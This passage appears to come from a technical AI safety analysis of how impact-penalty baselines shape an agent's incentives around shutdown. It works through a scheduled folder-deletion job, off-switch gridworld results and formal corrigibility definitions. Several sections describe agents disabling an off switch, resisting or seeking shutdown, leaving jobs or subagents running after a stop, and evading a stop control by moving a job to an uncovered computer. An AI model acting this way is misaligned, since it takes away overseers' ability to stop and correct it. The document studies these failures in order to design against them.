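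The guarantee is a theorem about a formal game. The agent's first priority is to wait for approval, and the impact penalty is only the fourth of five. Waiting may differ very little from doing nothing, so most of the protection against a harmful subagent probably comes from the person who can refuse to let the agent build it. That person needs to understand what the subagent will do after its first two idle turns.

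## What each baseline implies for the meaning of shutdown

People who switch an agent off usually expect it to stop making decisions and influencing events. But an agent that has built a subagent, or only scheduled a job, can keep influencing events after it stops making decisions. Every baseline except the starting state describes a world in which the agent is off, so a designer who picks a baseline also decides how responsible the agent is for processes it started that are still running when someone stops it.

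### Three meanings of "off"

Let $I(s)$ again be the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing. The baselines and forecasts contain three versions of being off:

- No action this step, $I(s_{t-1})$. The agent was running until a moment ago and pauses for one step, as in the stepwise baseline.
- No action from now on, $I^k(s_t)$. The agent was running until now and never acts again, as in an inaction rollout.
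- Never having run, $I^t(s_0)$. The agent has done nothing since the start, as in the initial inaction baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein's blocked signal is a stricter form of this.

The formulas differ mainly in their starting state. The states $s_{t-1}$ and $s_t$ reflect everything the agent has done so far, while $s_0$ reflects none of it. Naiff and Goel add that a question about the agent's future inaction is causal, while a question about a past in which it never acted is counterfactual. An operator can find out what happens if the agent stops now by stopping it, but a penalty based on a world in which the agent never ran always depends on a model, because nobody can observe that world.

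Stop controls also differ. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, distinguishes shutting an agent down or suspending it to disk from forcing it to repeat a null action for a while. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong call an agent interruptible if people can force it to idle in this way. Unlike an agent that is off, an idling agent may still be collecting rewards and penalties and may be free to act again later.

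### A job that runs tomorrow

Suppose a software agent schedules a clean-up job at 17:00 that will delete a shared folder at 02:00. At 18:00 an operator tells the agent to stop. A single command would still cancel the job. The deviation is 1 while the folder is missing and 0 otherwise. Each step lasts an hour, and the agent collects undiscounted penalties until noon the next day. A designer who uses forecasts compares them once, at a point after 02:00.

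| Meaning of "off" | Penalty if the job runs | Reason to cancel after the stop signal |
|---|---|---|
| No action this step | 0 | none |
| No action from now on | $\beta$ at 17:00, for scheduling the job | none, and an absolute measure adds $\beta$ for cancelling |
| Never having run | $\beta$ every hour from 02:00, or $10\beta$ by noon | yes, worth $10\beta$ |

An attainable utility penalty with a one-step comparison would also be close to 0 here, because the agent could still cancel the job an hour after scheduling it.

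The incentive from the initial inaction baseline continues after the deletion. If the operator only forces the agent to idle until 04:00, the agent then has a reason to restore the folder from a backup, which would avoid the penalties from 05:00 on, a total of $7\beta$.

Whether the operator would welcome this depends on the job. Suppose the agent had instead scheduled a backup that the company relies on. If the agent had never run, it would not have scheduled the backup, so if the deviation measure counts backups, the agent has a reason to cancel this job too. The starting-state baseline would also give the agent a reason to stop colleagues from editing files overnight.

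### Stopping while harm is under way

An agent with the stepwise baseline can stop at any moment without a penalty, which is what an operator wants from a stop control. But it also gets no penalty for stopping when a deletion is due in eight hours or, in the red light example, when the car is already rolling towards the pedestrian.

The initial inaction baseline has the opposite fault, because it gives the agent a reason to take one more action after the stop signal. If the agent still collects penalties after 18:00, cancelling the job is worth $10\beta$ to it, and the formula does not include the operator's instruction. The more harm the agent has under way, the stronger its reason to act.

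A designer can remove that reason by ending the scoring at shutdown. An agent that stops at 18:00 then never receives the penalties that would have started at 02:00, so it gains nothing by cancelling the job. But harm after shutdown also goes unpenalized, so an agent that the operators switch off at 18:00 every evening can schedule any job to run overnight, however harmful.

Ending the scoring at shutdown also affects whether the agent scores higher on or off. Suppose it can no longer cancel the job, earns 1 for each hour it works, and has $\beta = 3$. If it runs from 02:00 until noon, it earns 10 and loses 30. If somebody switches it off before the job runs, it gets 0, which is better by 20. With $\beta = 0.5$, it earns 10 and loses only 5 by running, so it does better by preventing the shutdown.

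*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proved a similar result for a simple model with a shutdown button. If the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, and might deliberately do harm to persuade its programmers to press it. Turner and colleagues likewise want an agent that accepts shutdown without trying to bring it about. A penalty that stops at shutdown makes this harder, because the difference between being on and being off then depends on how much damage the agent has already done.

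A forecast at the moment of stopping, like the one that Vika proposed for the end of an episode, repairs part of the problem. If the agent shuts down at step $T$, with $K$ steps left until noon, it would receive a final penalty of

$$F = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(I^k(s_T);\ I^k(s_T^{(0)})\big)$$

This penalty equals what the agent would have incurred by idling until noon, so getting itself switched off no longer reduces its penalty. In the example with $\beta = 3$, the agent gets −30 if it is off from 02:00 and −20 if it keeps working. It therefore prefers to stay on again, as any agent with a task reward does.

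If the agent can still cancel the job, $F$ is $10\beta$ if it stops at once and 0 if it cancels first. The effect depends on how the stop control works. If the control cuts the power, the agent can't react, and the forecast influences only what it does beforehand. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour of a sudden stop, and the agent plans to cancel the job at 20:00. The chance of a stop in the three hours before then is $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$, so the expected value of $F$ from leaving the job in place is about $1.4\beta$. The agent would do better to cancel earlier, or to write the job so that it runs only if the agent is still on to confirm it.

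If the agent instead carries out the stop instruction itself, the forecast gives it an incentive of $10\beta$ to finish cancelling before it obeys. Cancelling takes only a moment here, but if the effect took weeks to undo, the agent would have a reason to stay on for weeks.

With inaction rollouts and the stepwise baseline, it doesn't matter when the scoring ends, because the agent received its penalty at 17:00, before anyone wanted to stop it. This is an advantage when people must be able to switch the agent off without negotiating with it. But as with the open door, the agent has no reason to cancel the job later, even if it is still running normally.

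### Whether the agent accepts being switched off

So far the deviation measure has only counted a folder. Attainable utility and relative reachability also measure what the agent itself can do, so shutdown is a large change in its own right. Take Turner and colleagues' auxiliary function that pays 1 for every step in which the agent is on, which is worth 250 to a running agent at $\gamma = 0.996$ and 0 to one that is off. With an absolute penalty, the deviations are:

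| Comparison world | Agent accepts the stop | Agent disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, with forecasts | 0 | 250 |
| Idle since the start, and operators switch the idle agent off too | 0 | 250 |
| Idle since the start, and operators leave the idle agent on | 250 | 0 |
| Never switched on | 0 | 250 |
| Current state | 250 | 0 |

Counting only losses reduces every penalty of 250 for disabling the switch to 0, because staying on is a gain. It leaves the penalties of 250 for accepting the stop unchanged.

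The off-switch results of Krakovna and colleagues cover the case where the idle agent is shut down too. They used a gridworld introduced by Turner and colleagues, in which an agent that never touches the switch shuts down early. With the initial inaction baseline, agents with loss-only penalties disabled the switch and agents with absolute penalties left it alone, as the table predicts. Agents with the unreachability penalty also left it alone, presumably because an agent that has disabled the switch can no longer reach the state where the baseline agent ends up.

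With the starting-state baseline, the agent also left the switch alone under every penalty tested. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this is because disabling the switch is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' own off-switch experiment, however, the agent with a starting-state baseline disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1.

The choice of penalty weight may explain much of the difference. Turner and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.67, while Krakovna and colleagues chose whichever weight gave the best hidden safety score. In a gridworld where the best behaviour is to leave the switch alone and never reach the goal, a weight high enough to paralyse the agent gets a perfect score. The starting-state result is therefore weak evidence that an agent with a penalty weight low enough to be useful would accept shutdown. The evidence that loss-only penalties fail is stronger, because their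 penalty for disabling the switch is 0 at any weight.

Operators most often switch an agent off because of something it did, and the experiment leaves this case out. If the operator stops the agent at 18:00 because of the clean-up job, the agent would still be on had it been idle all day. Compared with that world, accepting the stop is a loss of 250 and disabling the switch is no change. Both the absolute and the loss-only penalty then favour resistance, at least if the agent is penalised for the step that takes it into the off state. The initial inaction baseline therefore supports shutdown only when the shutdown would have happened even if the agent had done nothing.

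The incentive reverses if the baseline is an agent that was never switched on instead of an idle one. An agent that does not exist can achieve nothing, so its attainable utility is naturally 0. Every step in which the real agent is running then counts as a gain of 250, and a penalty on absolute change gives it a reason to switch itself off. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this because their variables describe the world, and none depends too directly on whether the AI is running.

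The current-state baseline has the worst incentives of all. It compares shutdown with a state in which the agent is still running, so accepting shutdown counts as a large loss. Turner objected that this would make agents avoid shutdown. The objection puzzled the commenter who had suggested the baseline on Vika's post, because an agent that lets itself be shut down seemed to be having the least impact.

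With the stepwise baseline, an agent incurs no impact penalty for accepting the stop, whatever the operator's motive, because the no-op leads to the same shutdown. This is the strongest argument for using the baseline in an agent that people need to be able to stop, but it applies only to the agent's acceptance of the stop, not to the state in which the stop leaves the world.

### What formal definitions require of the off state

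Researchers working on corrigibility have had to specify what an agent should leave behind when it shuts down. Soares and colleagues first model shutdown as a property of the agent's last action, such as powering itself down. They then drop this simplification because an agent can build a successor that nobody can stop and then switch off its own hardware. The function that scores shutdown must therefore also depend on what the agent did before anyone pressed the shutdown button. They also require that an agent build subagents only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.

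They leave the content of that function open and illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has started to put up a building. When the stop signal comes, the agent could immediately let go of its heavy machinery, which might endanger people nearby. It could also take down everything it has started to build, which would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. Letting go corresponds closely to the baseline of no action from now on, and dismantling the building corresponds closely to the baseline in which the agent never ran. The obvious answer, bringing the machinery to a safe halt and leaving the walls standing, matches neither baseline.

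Soares and colleagues doubt that instructions to dispose of dangerous materials would be safe, because an agent might carry them out in an unintended way. An agent also should not preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, since it might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

They also analyse agents that receive compensation to make them indifferent to the shutdown button. Suppose such an agent writes the software for construction machinery. Even if the designers attach a huge penalty to machinery that keeps running after someone presses the button, the agent would give up nothing to make the machinery stop, because the compensation cancels the penalty. Making an agent indifferent to whether it is on can therefore also make it indifferent to what it leaves running.

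*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* treats a stop as a change of reward. In its simulated car factory, each new petrol car earns −2 instead of 2 once people have pressed the button. The agent keeps working and builds electric cars, which earn 1 each. A designer could similarly reward an agent for winding down properly after the signal, but would have to specify what that involves.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines the off state more strictly, using a variable $S$ that is 0 only if the AI system and any subagents have shut down. $S$ is separate from the agent's decision to obey, so the model can represent an agent that tries to shut down but fails because it created subagents that won't stop. An agent is obedient if a request to shut down leads to $S = 0$ with certainty. If the clean-up job counts as a subagent, an agent that stops at 18:00 and leaves the job running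 has disobeyed.

If the job does not count as a subagent, the damage is covered by a condition called caution. An agent is cautious if the person's expected utility would be at least 0, a neutral level, if it shut down. The condition is meant to keep an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the agent's work adds 5 to the user's utility and losing the folder subtracts 20. Stopping the agent at 18:00 gives the user −15, while letting it continue and cancel the job gives 5. A user who shuts the agent down only when this is better than letting it continue would leave it on.

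An agent that always schedules such a job is not cautious, but caution is an average over everything that might happen. An agent that schedules the job in one run out of ten has an expected value under shutdown of $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-15) = 3$, so it meets the condition, even though the user still loses the folder if the agent is shut down on an evening when the job is scheduled. Caution also depends only on how things turn out for the user, not on who cancels the job.

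Nayebi defines the off state differently in two versions of the same game. In the single-step version, a state consists of the environment and a marker for whether the agent is on or off. Once the marker is off it stays off, but the environment keeps changing, so tomorrow's job would run. In the multi-step version, choosing OFF sends the whole game into a final state with a fixed utility per round. That state never changes, so the job never runs.

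This simplification matters for the guarantees. Nayebi's measure of long-term benefit compares the actual outcome with that of an immediate shutdown, and in every round it values that shutdown by the starting state. It is in effect a starting-state baseline with the agent off. The comparison omits damage that occurs after a shutdown unless the fixed utility of being off already includes it. The multi-step definition requires every subagent to meet the same conditions as its creator in all later rounds, but a scheduled job that makes no decisions would probably not qualify as a subagent.

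Nayebi also adds a measure of how much control people have lost and, using the stepwise comparison again, forbids any action expected to raise it more than a no-op would. Scheduling a risky job can raise the measure at 17:00, but letting the job run is the no-op, so letting it run passes the test by definition.

### A stop that also cancels the agent's jobs

The operator of the clean-up agent would probably like a stop control that halts the agent and cancels whatever it has scheduled. That is close to Carey and Everitt's off state. A designer could build this control into the stepwise baseline by replacing the no-op with a press of the control, though this variant does not come from the papers.

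At 17:00 the folder is intact whether the agent schedules the job or the operator presses stop, so scheduling brings no penalty. The same is true every hour until 01:00. Pressing stop at 01:00 would cancel the job, so the agent receives a penalty of $\beta$ when the folder disappears at 02:00. By 03:00 the folder is missing in either case, and there is no further penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by cancelling the job at any time up to 01:00, and cancelling brings no penalty itself. If the operator stops the agent at 18:00, the stop control cancels the job, so the agent doesn't need to ask for more time.

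For processes that the control can reach, this removes the conflict between penalizing earlier effects and accepting a stop. It also gives the agent no reason to stop a colleague's work or return a rescued vase to its belt, because the control affects neither. It doesn't help with the open door, because no stop control would close it. The deviation measure also has to be based on the state of the world rather than the agent's abilities, or every hour the agent runs would count as a large change.

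The agent can avoid the penalty by moving the job to a computer that the control does not cover. Pressing the control at 01:00 then no longer saves the folder, so the folder is missing in both worlds at 02:00 and the penalty is 0. Moving the job brings no penalty either, because the folder is still there at the time. A designer would need to add a penalty for reducing what the control can stop. Nayebi's agent has a similar penalty for changes in whether the off switch works. But Nayebi counts the switch as working if the agent itself ends up off, so the test would also have to cover the agent's jobs.
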